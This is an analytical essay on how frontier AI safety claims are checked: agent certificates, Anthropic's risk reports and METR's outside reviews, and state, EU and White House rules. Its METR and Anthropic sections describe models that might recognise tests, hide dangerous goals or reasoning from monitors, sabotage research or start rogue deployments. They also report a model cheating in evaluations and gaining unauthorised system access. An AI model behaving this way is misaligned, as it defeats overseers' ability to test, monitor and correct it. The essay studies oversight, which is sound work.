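| SOC 2, Type 2 | Those controls operated over several months | Whether its answers or actions are harmful |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation has a working system for managing AI risks | How often the model fails |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | The certifier follows rules on competence and procedure | Everything, since it applies only to certifiers |
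| AIUC-1 | An agent met the requirements and passed certain tests | Untested attacks, later versions, and harms checked only on paper |

The security specialist Zeltser advises buyers to look closely at the AIUC-1 controls under "Safety" and "Society", because a company can satisfy some of them with documentation alone. He also recommends asking for the latest quarterly results, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

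Companies tend to advertise the certificate more broadly than that. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI agents to accounting firms, announced that its audit by Schellman, Desai's firm, "validates that Fieldguide's AI agents operate safely". The certificate is some evidence of this, and better evidence than a policy. But a buyer would need to know which attacks the testers tried, how many succeeded and which safety requirements Fieldguide met through documentation.

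Suppose testers make 300 attempts to trick an agent into leaking customer data, and all of them fail. By the rule of three, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%, and at that rate a criminal who automated 1,000 attempts would expect about ten leaks. This bound applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. If the supplier replaces the model the next day, customers could use the new version for three months before anyone tests it.

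Pairing the two schemes could help with the replacement problem. SOC 2 auditors already examine how a company approves and records changes to its software. If they also checked which version of the agent the testers attacked and when the company replaced it, customers could at least see whether the test results still applied to the product they were using.

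## Anthropic's risk reports and METR's outside reviews

A customer can't learn from these certificates whether an AI model might contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic makes its own case on that question in documents it calls risk reports. In each, the company describes ways its models could cause catastrophic harm, presents evidence about each one, and judges how high the risk is. Most of the evidence comes from its own tests, monitoring and staff. The nonprofit evaluator METR has reviewed several of these arguments with access to material the public can't see, and has published its disagreements.

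### How the argument works

Anthropic's February 2026 report on its model Claude Opus 4.6 concerned sabotage, meaning autonomous actions by the model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The company considered eight ways this could happen, such as the model poisoning the training data of future models or sabotaging government decisions. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also made four general claims. It said that its training methods were unlikely to give a model dangerous goals and that its tests had found no such goals in Opus 4.6. It also said that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests, and that the model's limited abilities, together with monitoring, would make ambitious harmful actions very difficult.

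The claim about hiding determines how strong the clean test results are as evidence of safety. Suppose a safe model always passes the tests. If the tests would catch a dangerous model 90% of the time, a pass is ten times as likely for a safe model as for a dangerous one. If a dangerous model can often recognise a test and behave well during it, so that the tests catch it only 30% of the time, the ratio falls to about 1.4, though Anthropic would publish the same result.

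Later that month, Anthropic promised to issue a risk report every three to six months. The commitment is in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The first *Risk Report* (2026) covered automated research and chemical and biological weapons as well as sabotage. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, calls the reports valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

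### When Anthropic must seek a review

Under version 3.0, Anthropic's experts draft the report and other staff criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, then approve it and decide whether to go ahead with any release or development that depends on it. After that, they send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who appoint some of the company's directors. If the policy requires an outside review, the reviewer receives the report within a week of the board and has 30 days to comment publicly. A reviewer may therefore start work after the executives have made their decision. Anthropic hopes to have the review finished before the board and the Trust consider the report.

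A review is required only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". In version 3.0, a model counted as highly capable if Anthropic concluded that it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. A report is significantly redacted if someone who read only the public version could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. Anthropic's executives, its board or the Trust can decide whether a report is significantly redacted.

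Anthropic chooses the reviewer, who must have relevant expertise, no financial interest in the company and good reasons to be candid. The reviewer should not, for example, be a team whose "revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on" Anthropic and similar companies. The reviewer sees the whole report, except for anything Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, and publishes its view of the evidence, the reasoning and the redactions. It must protect confidential information but is otherwise free to criticise the company. These conditions are stricter than those Gujarat's factories faced when they hired their own auditors, though the company under review still chooses its reviewer.

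Later versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gave the Trust a larger role. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request a review of any risk report, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewer. Version 3.0 of the policy promised the final, unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance, and Anthropic expected some employees to object if the public version left out too much. Since a July revision, Anthropic has had to show the unredacted report to only 200 employees. Anthropic attributes this change to its rapid growth and the sensitivity of some of the information, but fewer people can now notice a misleading redaction.

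### What METR's questions turned up

METR's reviews so far have been voluntary pilots. The first ran from August to October 2025 and covered an earlier sabotage report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the unredacted report, a critique by an internal team, sample data from its alignment tests and internal evidence about the model's autonomy. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that the company knew of no reason why the model's written reasoning might look misleadingly innocent.

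Models like Opus 4 write out a chain of thought before they answer, and Anthropic's monitoring depends partly on reading it. If training penalized a model for writing about bad intentions, innocent-looking reasoning is weaker evidence that its intentions are good. Anthropic first said it had applied a negligible amount of this pressure to the model's reasoning. After METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Anthropic later acknowledged that METR's questions had exposed internal miscommunications and helped speed up some changes in its practices.

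This valuable finding came from a follow-up question. Nobody could have found the mistake by comparing the public report with the unredacted one, because Anthropic's staff were mistaken themselves.

METR relied on Anthropic's word for other answers. It could not verify the company's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, although similarity to those models was part of the case for safety. METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers to the checklist. Anthropic invited volunteers and let METR contact other staff privately, but METR had completed only one interview when it published. That employee's account had no substantial inconsistencies with the checklist. If one in ten of the relevant staff knew of a false answer, one interview would have had a 10% chance of reaching such a person.

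METR acknowledged this weakness when it published the review, writing that for many claims it "had to assume that Anthropic was providing good-faith responses". It expected verification to become more important and warned that its current practices "would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review".

METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from the two models was very low. Its main disagreement with Anthropic was over hidden reasoning. METR thought Opus 4 could in theory have learned to recognise tests, or to pursue bad goals, without writing anything that revealed it, and that Anthropic was too confident that its tests would have detected this. METR still considered this unlikely, largely because the model's abilities were limited.

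An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, some of them new. According to Anthropic (2025), its edits after the reviews clarified its account of the situation and did not add safeguards. The drop therefore mostly reflects improvements in the argument rather than in the model's safety.

### Two versions of the Opus 4.6 review

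For its March 2026 review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version and a draft of the internal critique, and it got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR thought all five redactions were justified on balance and found that the redacted information influenced its conclusions little, while the answers mattered more. For instance, Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. It then told METR privately that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model's real performance was probably lower. METR became slightly less worried about this ability and slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

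Anthropic must commission an outside review only when it has heavily redacted a risk report, but METR learned more by asking about things the report did not contain at all. This is a reason to doubt that heavy redaction is the right trigger for compulsory review.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide dangerous goals. Anthropic relied heavily on artificial test scenarios and had not investigated in depth how often the model recognised them. METR also knew of some low-severity misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, which suggested there could be more. In its own tests, METR had found Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs, compared with 5 for the previous model, though it had not checked the two in the same way. METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if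 customers had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

Anthropic revised its report on 3 March in response to a draft of METR's review, and METR then removed two significant and six minor issues from the review. METR (2026) published a review of each version and recommends its review of the original, which shows what Anthropic had written before it received METR's feedback. If METR had published only the later review, readers would have seen a better argument and underestimated how many problems an outside reviewer had found.

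### Sixteen employees

The May 2026 review covered one section of the February risk report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. The worry is that AI systems able to replace human researchers could speed up AI progress or weapons research too quickly for anyone to respond. Opus 4.6 scored too well on most of Anthropic's automated autonomy tests for them to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

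The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic contacted the five people who gave worrying answers and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) and its March review together show how the answers changed.

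| | Less than a 50% chance | Likely | Already possible | No direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 11 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| After Anthropic's follow-up | 15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| As Anthropic summarised them | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic told METR that the person in the last column had clearly been answering a different question. That may be true, but a missing answer still doesn't count as a "no".

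The follow-up could also correct mistakes in only one direction. If one of the other eleven had misread the question and underestimated the model, nobody would have asked them about it. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

Even 16 genuine answers of "less than 50%" would have been weak support for a "very low" risk, because that was the lowest option on the form. An employee who privately put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 1%. The form also told employees that the survey was a main input in deciding whether to rule out a higher risk level, and asked about abilities "we don't expect to see". METR's earlier randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity had left it sceptical that people can judge the effect of AI on their own work.

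METR also objected to Anthropic's reasoning. It argued that AI could greatly accelerate research without fully automating it, for instance by doing all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction. It added that Anthropic had assumed, without much argument, that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields.

Anthropic gave METR material that the public had not seen: the survey questions, an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring the pace of its research, and examples of mistakes the model made. METR considered some of this meaningful further evidence that the risk was low, but not enough. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and said it would probably have disagreed with that conclusion if it had had to rely on Anthropic's evidence alone. It eventually agreed because of its own evaluations, and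 because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. The risk report and METR's agreement are therefore not two findings that support each other.

As in March, METR (2026) published both an original and an updated review. It dropped one significant and one minor issue from the update because it expected Anthropic to correct the summary of the survey. It also recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an answer option for chances below 1%.

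Anthropic had the right to veto publication of both 2026 reviews. It used this control only once, in March, when METR reworded its description of a minor issue to reveal less about how the model was trained. Anthropic also let METR say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if a review never appeared and inferred that Anthropic had blocked it. METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions, not a veto.

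### Access to four companies' internal models

In the same month METR published a different kind of assessment, its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). For the report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to models they were using internally and information about how they used and monitored those models.

| | 2026 reviews of Anthropic's reports | Frontier Risk Report |
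|---|---|---|
| Who made the argument | Anthropic, with METR as critic | METR |
| Tests of models | METR drew on tests it had run for other purposes | METR tested each company's most capable internal models and could read their raw chains of thought |
| Who could stop publication | Anthropic could veto each review | No company could veto the report, but each could withdraw before approving the use of its information |
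| Non-public information | Anthropic could redact it | Each company could redact it or make it anonymous |

Because METR was no longer responding to a company's argument, it could choose the question. It asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that in February and March they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not to make it highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring. It expected that to change substantially within months. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's conclusion about the same period, since a small rogue deployment falls far short of a catastrophe. But it is much more worrying than readers might have guessed from Anthropic's description of the risk as "very low but not negligible".

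Access to internal models also fills a gap in METR's earlier method. METR had twice relied on a model's uneventful public use when it agreed with Anthropic, but a model that is never released has no public use to examine.

METR still depended on the companies in several ways, which it described in unusual detail. It could test the models itself, but it relied on the companies for information about how they used and monitored those models. It mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, so some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. It tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment". METR said that its work relies on good relationships with the companies, and that this had influenced the project's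 design and smaller decisions.

The right to withdraw silently is the most serious of these limits. Readers know that four companies took part, but not whether a fifth withdrew because it expected a bad result. If companies with worse practices are more likely to leave, the ones that remain will look better than the industry as a whole. The Anthropic reviews were stronger in this respect because METR could announce that they were happening.

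### The August 2026 report

Anthropic's next risk report had less outside scrutiny. The Trust could have requested a review but had not, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* and the blogger thezvi's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The report did include a review by Claude, but Claude is Anthropic's own model, so this was not an outside review. Anthropic also said it had not met the condition for a mandatory review. The policy now counts a model as highly capable if it could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI had doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic reported that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

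Unfortunately, nobody outside Anthropic reviewed this report through the Trust. The report covered an internal model that Anthropic described as "somewhat more capable" than Claude Mythos 5 and does not plan to release. Outsiders will not have months of public use to reassure them about the model, so it is hard for them to judge it without such a review.

The report was nevertheless more candid than it would have been if Anthropic had only wanted to reassure people. Anthropic disclosed that it had left its biology classifiers off for contractors' conversations for eleven months. Thezvi, who had been sceptical of risk reports, wrote that Anthropic had revealed alarming information it did not have to disclose. Under the policy's schedule, the next report is due by February 2027.

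### Whether the reviews change anything

METR's published disagreements are the best evidence that outside review is a real check on a company's claims. METR wrote that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, and Anthropic let it publish that. The reviews also led Anthropic to correct a false belief about its own training. Even preparing for outside review can help, as it did when Anthropic found the transcripts missing from its July scan.

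But none of these reviews could have delayed a release. Anthropic (2026) says it published the Opus 4.6 sabotage report on 10 February, and METR's official review began the next day. By the time METR finished assessing the section on automated research, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. METR also repeated some objections. In October 2025 it questioned whether Anthropic's tests could detect a model that recognised them as tests, and it raised much the same problem in March.

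Gujarat's regulator could punish the plants that its auditors exposed, but a developer faces no comparable penalty when METR finds that the developer's risk report doesn't support its conclusion. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer can proceed despite the criticism.

Both views also lack evidence about what Anthropic would do if a reviewer rejected its overall conclusion. METR agreed with that conclusion every time, so Anthropic never had to choose between stopping and ignoring a reviewer who thought the risk was too high. The reviews do show that Anthropic will accept criticism of its reasoning.

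Research on the wider industry is less encouraging. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 Belfer Center paper by Stephen Casper and colleagues, covers 1,120 findings from 449 evaluations by governments, academics and independent evaluators. Casper and colleagues counted 179 findings as significant risks. For 154 of these (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and linked to the finding, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model. Of 211 adverse findings, 40 had some documented influence on policy by governments or other policymakers, and only one led to binding action.

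The 86% covers all findings without a documented response, including any that a company fixed quietly or announced fixing without crediting the evaluator, so it is not the share of risks that companies ignored. Companies may have acted on only the other 25 findings and publicised them all, or acted on 100 and publicised a quarter. Outsiders can't tell which, though companies that did fix the problems could usually say so without revealing much. The Belfer Center study recommends formal procedures for responding to findings and verifying the fixes, modelled on those in industries such as food, drugs and transport.

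## What new laws and the White House accord require of frontier developers

METR could review Anthropic's risk reports only because Anthropic agreed. The first safety promises that governments sought from AI companies were also voluntary. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight commitments to the Biden White House, including promises to test models before release, protect model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from theft, and report publicly what their models can and can't do.

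In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into a detailed rubric and scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about their behaviour. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54%.

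These scores measure disclosure more directly than conduct. A company that protects its weights very well but publishes nothing about it gets a zero, and a company with poor security could still earn points by describing that security confidently on a web page. Companies also have the best reason to keep quiet when the subject is security. Suppose that 30% of companies with good security publish enough to earn a point, and 10% of those with poor security do. If an outsider initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a company's weights are safe, a zero should lower that estimate only to 44%.

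The scores are better evidence about promises to publish something, because a company keeps those promises by publishing. Wang and colleagues want companies to disclose how they meet each commitment, in enough detail for others to check. Some of the newer laws require some of this disclosure.

### Who the Illinois law covers

Illinois was the first US state to require independent safety audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Its provisions on frontier developers are the same in the engrossed text, which the Senate sent to the House, and the enrolled text, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed in July 2026.

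A company is a frontier developer under the Act if it trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. It is a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large developers need a framework and an audit. A smaller frontier developer still has to publish basic information about its model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

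The Act defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have contributed by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The user distress described in OpenAI's figures falls well outside this definition.

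The definition of a reportable incident is narrow too. Developers have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", but most incidents that qualify involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to provoke such deception. Anthropic would probably not have had to report the false tip to the Philadelphia police, or even the four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems.

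Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the Act requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with the state from 1 January 2027, when whistleblower protections also begin. The framework and audit duties start a year later. Until then, the whistleblower protections could matter a good deal, since an employee who knows that a record is false can report it without waiting for an audit.

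### A framework the developer writes itself

From 2028, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it secures unreleased model weights, how it uses third parties, and how it manages risks from models it uses only internally.

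The Act lists the subjects a framework must cover but mostly lets the developer decide how to address them. In particular, the developer sets the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous enough to need safeguards, and it can change them. If it materially modifies the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's approval for the change.

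Suppose a framework requires extra safeguards once a model raises amateurs' success at a weapons-related laboratory task by 30 percentage points. The developer's tests find an increase of 25 points, so it releases the model without the safeguards. An auditor could repeat the tests, get the same result and correctly report that the developer followed its framework. But the model would still be unsafe if an increase of 15 points were already dangerous.

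The penalties also give developers a reason to write vague frameworks. A developer that promises to test its filters every month breaks the law if it misses a month, but it is much harder to catch if it promises only to test them "at appropriate intervals." Publishing the frameworks partly offsets this incentive, because customers and critics can see which ones are vague.

### What the auditor does

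Each year, a large developer must hire a third party to audit its compliance with Section 10 of the Act. That section covers the duty to follow a framework, the reports that developers publish with new models, the summaries of internal risks that they send to the state, their redactions, and the ban on misleading statements. On a plain reading, the auditor must therefore consider whether the company's public claims about catastrophic risk are true. This would be a large improvement on an audit that only matched published figures to internal logs.

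The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience with people who understand the safety of frontier models, and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The meaning of that phrase is settled for company accounts but much less so for AI safety, so two competent auditors could do very different amounts of work.

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but it can't make the payment or its size depend on the result. The Act doesn't define "financial interest" or address whether the auditor may also sell consulting services to the developer or have helped design the developer's controls. A large consulting contract might count as a financial interest, but a court or the attorney general would have to decide.

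The developer also chooses the auditor and can replace her the next year. Suppose an audit costs $2 million, and an unfavourable report would cut the auditor's chance of being rehired from 90% to 50%. That report would cost her an expected $800,000 in the next year's fees alone. The developer could not legally offer her an $800,000 bonus for a clean report, but it can decline to rehire her, as plants in Gujarat could before the reform.

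The developer must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. But it may require her to read them on its premises and forbid her to take notes or keep copies. These precautions make sense for a document about biological weapons, but if the developer applied them to every log and ticket, the auditor would find it hard to compare two sets of records, or this year's records with last year's.

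The Act refers to "materials" and doesn't expressly mention testing models or interviewing staff. An auditor could make a good case that both are reasonably necessary, since METR learned more from asking questions than from reading Anthropic's redacted passages. A developer that wanted a quick audit could argue that the Act entitles the auditor only to documents.

The auditor's signed report must state whether the developer "substantially complied" with Section 10, describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. It must also list the people who worked on the audit, disclose conflicts of interest, and explain the method and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed. Readers could then at least tell whether the audit tested models or checked signatures. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the report and doesn't require a developer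 to wait for it before releasing a model.

### What the public and the state can see

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy. It may remove what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It has to describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full report while the model is in use and for five years afterward.

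The developer, not the auditor, makes the redactions. But the rules on redaction are in Section 10, so the next audit should cover them. If the developer redacted an auditor's main criticism as a "trade secret", the next auditor could report it, though only a year later.

The developer also sends the same redacted version to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. If they ask for the report, the Act gives them access "with redactions". Another provision exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public records requests, so the Illinois General Assembly evidently expected that officials might sometimes obtain one, perhaps from a developer that volunteers it or during an investigation. But the audit provisions give them no routine right to the full report, so they may have to rely on a document the developer has edited when deciding whether to investigate it.

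### Penalties and honest mistakes

Only the attorney general can sue under the Act, and can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include skipping the audit, failing to publish a required document, making a prohibited statement and breaking the developer's own framework. $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. These penalties are unlikely to deter a rich developer by themselves, but it might lose customers after a public finding that it broke its safety promises.

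Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. Neither rule applies to a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances".

That defence requires a developer's statement to be both reasonable and made in good faith. Suppose an executive announces that a model can't help anyone make a biological weapon, and later evidence shows that it can. If her staff had run several strong tests and found no sign of that ability, she would probably have a defence. If she sincerely believed the claim because nobody had run any tests, she acted in good faith, but her statement was hardly reasonable.

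This exception is sensible, because without it companies might say nothing about risks they don't fully understand. But it makes compliance records valuable in court, because a completed checklist could persuade a judge that an executive had reasonable grounds for her claim, even if nobody had thought about the answers. Judges in discrimination cases often treated the existence of a policy similarly. The exception would work better if courts asked what the checks could have detected.

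### Who judges whether the framework is good enough?

An auditor can confirm that a developer follows its framework without judging whether the framework would prevent a catastrophe. The Act's text can be read in two ways on who should make that judgement.

On the narrower reading, the auditor checks "compliance with the requirements of this Section" and doesn't judge whether the framework is strong enough. The section requires the framework to describe the developer's approach to each subject but sets no maximum level of risk. The auditor's recommendations cover how the developer can improve its compliance. The state agency can't reject a weak framework either, although from 2029 it must report annually and can recommend changes to the Act. On this reading, the developer and members of the public who read what the developer publishes have to judge the framework themselves.

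The broader reading starts from the definition of a framework as protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A document that could not plausibly mitigate those risks might not qualify as a framework. The auditor must also assess internal controls in detail, and good auditing practice tests both whether a control is well designed and whether it operates. If a developer's filter ran every day but missed 90% of dangerous requests, an auditor who called the control satisfactory would be doing her job badly. The ban on misleading statements also supports this reading, because a developer that describes a weak framework as strong protection may be misleading the public.

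The broader reading is persuasive for controls but much less so for thresholds. An auditor has professional methods for deciding whether a filter does what the framework requires, but the Act gives her no comparable basis for telling a developer that its threshold should be 15 points instead of 30. Developers will probably argue for the narrow reading, and an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to agree. Illinois could settle much of this by requiring auditors to state separately whether the developer followed its framework and whether the framework was adequate.

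### California and New York

Illinois modelled its law substantially on those of California and New York, but neither of those requires an annual audit as Illinois does, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* says that both older laws protect whistleblowers and require developers to report incidents and produce transparency reports that include risk assessments.

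California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about it. The good-faith exception is the same as in Illinois. Developers must describe how they use outside evaluators, but they don't have to hire any. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets similar duties and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. A permanent office could build expertise in reading the reports, which an attorney general with many other cases may lack.

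An early dispute under SB 53 was about the meaning of OpenAI's framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards the framework required. OpenAI had treated the model as having "High" cybersecurity capability, and the group argued that this classification required safeguards against the model acting on bad goals of its own. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined that capability with long-range autonomy, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked, but it acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

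The allegation is unproven, and OpenAI may be reading the framework as its staff intended. But OpenAI wrote the ambiguous rule, interpreted it and judged that its own model fell outside it. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. A similar rule for safety frameworks would give developers a reason to write them clearly. An audit like the one Illinois requires would also have helped, if only because an outside auditor would have had to choose a reading and defend it.

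Two California bills from 2025 addressed problems that SB 53 leaves open. SB 813 proposed that the state designate private organisations to set safety standards and certify developers against them, so that developers would not set their own criteria. In its original form, the bill would also have given certified developers a defence in some lawsuits over injuries. But if developers could choose among certifiers, they might pick the most lenient, and the legal defence would have given them more reason to do so.

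AB 1405 proposed that people who audit AI systems enrol in a public state registry, and that others be able to report auditors' misconduct. The registry would let a client or regulator find out whether anyone had complained about an auditor, though it couldn't show that the auditor was good. It would also make it harder for a discredited firm to start again under a new name.

### External evaluation in the EU

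The EU puts more emphasis on testing models. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, secure them and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, but still has to comply with the Act by other means.

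Developers that sign the safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. The second exception allows for the shortage of such evaluators, but a developer might also fail to find one because it offered little money or access. The code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of an adequate search.

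An outside evaluation can show that a model helps amateurs make a weapon, regardless of what the developer's framework permits. It might reveal little about whether staff follow the release procedure on a busy weekend, which an Illinois audit should cover. A developer subject to both would face a much better check than either provides alone.

Unlike the Illinois Act, the code also separates the question of whether a framework is adequate from the question of whether staff have followed it. A developer must consider both when it reviews its framework. It does this review itself and chooses its own tiers of acceptable risk. But it must give the EU's AI Office unredacted access to the framework, and the office has legal powers to evaluate models or appoint experts to do so. The office can therefore challenge the developer's conclusions, if it has enough skilled staff to use those powers.

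| Rules | Outside check on a developer | Who sets the main thresholds | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | None required | The developer | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Oversight office, but no required audit | The developer | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual compliance audit from 2028 | The developer | $1 million, then $3 million |
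| EU AI Act and code | External model evaluation, with exceptions | The developer, subject to the AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### The White House accord

The US federal government has chosen a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. xAI is part of SpaceX, which the White House lists as the signatory. Mascellino describes the accord's four layers of checks. Stan reports that the companies agreed in December to the dates in this table.

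| Layer | What it involves | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitoring models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keeping them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Checking that the controls work and that staff fix problems | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
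| External auditor or evaluator | Assessing whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receiving reports from the other three layers and making sure that the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

Somewhat oddly, companies have to hire their auditors a month before they need minimum standards for the controls the auditors will assess. An auditor who arrives early could point out weaknesses while the standards are still drafts, but if she helps write them, she will later be judging her own work.

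There is a good case for the accord. It should put outside auditors in place a year before the Illinois requirement begins, and its controls cover unintended hacking even when nobody is hurt, which the Illinois Act mostly doesn't. The auditors are to check whether the controls work, which is more useful than checking whether a company followed its own document. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which they can revise faster than a legislature can amend a law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the framework in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation,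 but notes that it leaves questions unanswered.

The most important of those questions is who can be an auditor. Desai objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with very different rigour. One might hire experts who spend months attacking its models, while another might hire the consultants who designed its controls to review a few of the easy ones. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, published methods and independent reviews of the auditors' work. She also points out that people who understand model behaviour and people who understand assurance have different skills, and that neither group is automatically qualified to assess everything.

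Desai's objection is correct, even though stricter qualifications could bring business to her own firm and keep out cheaper rivals. Anyone can check the two-page accord for a definition of independence. The Illinois Act's rules on financial interests and contingent fees are modest, but the accord has no equivalent. In 2028, a signatory that also counts as a large developer in Illinois will need an auditor who meets the state's conditions, so it could sensibly hire one now.

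The accord's auditors report to a board committee, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish the auditors' findings. Outsiders may therefore learn only that an audit took place, which is very weak evidence of safety. On a scorecard like the one Wang and colleagues made, all six companies could still get full marks for hiring an auditor on time.

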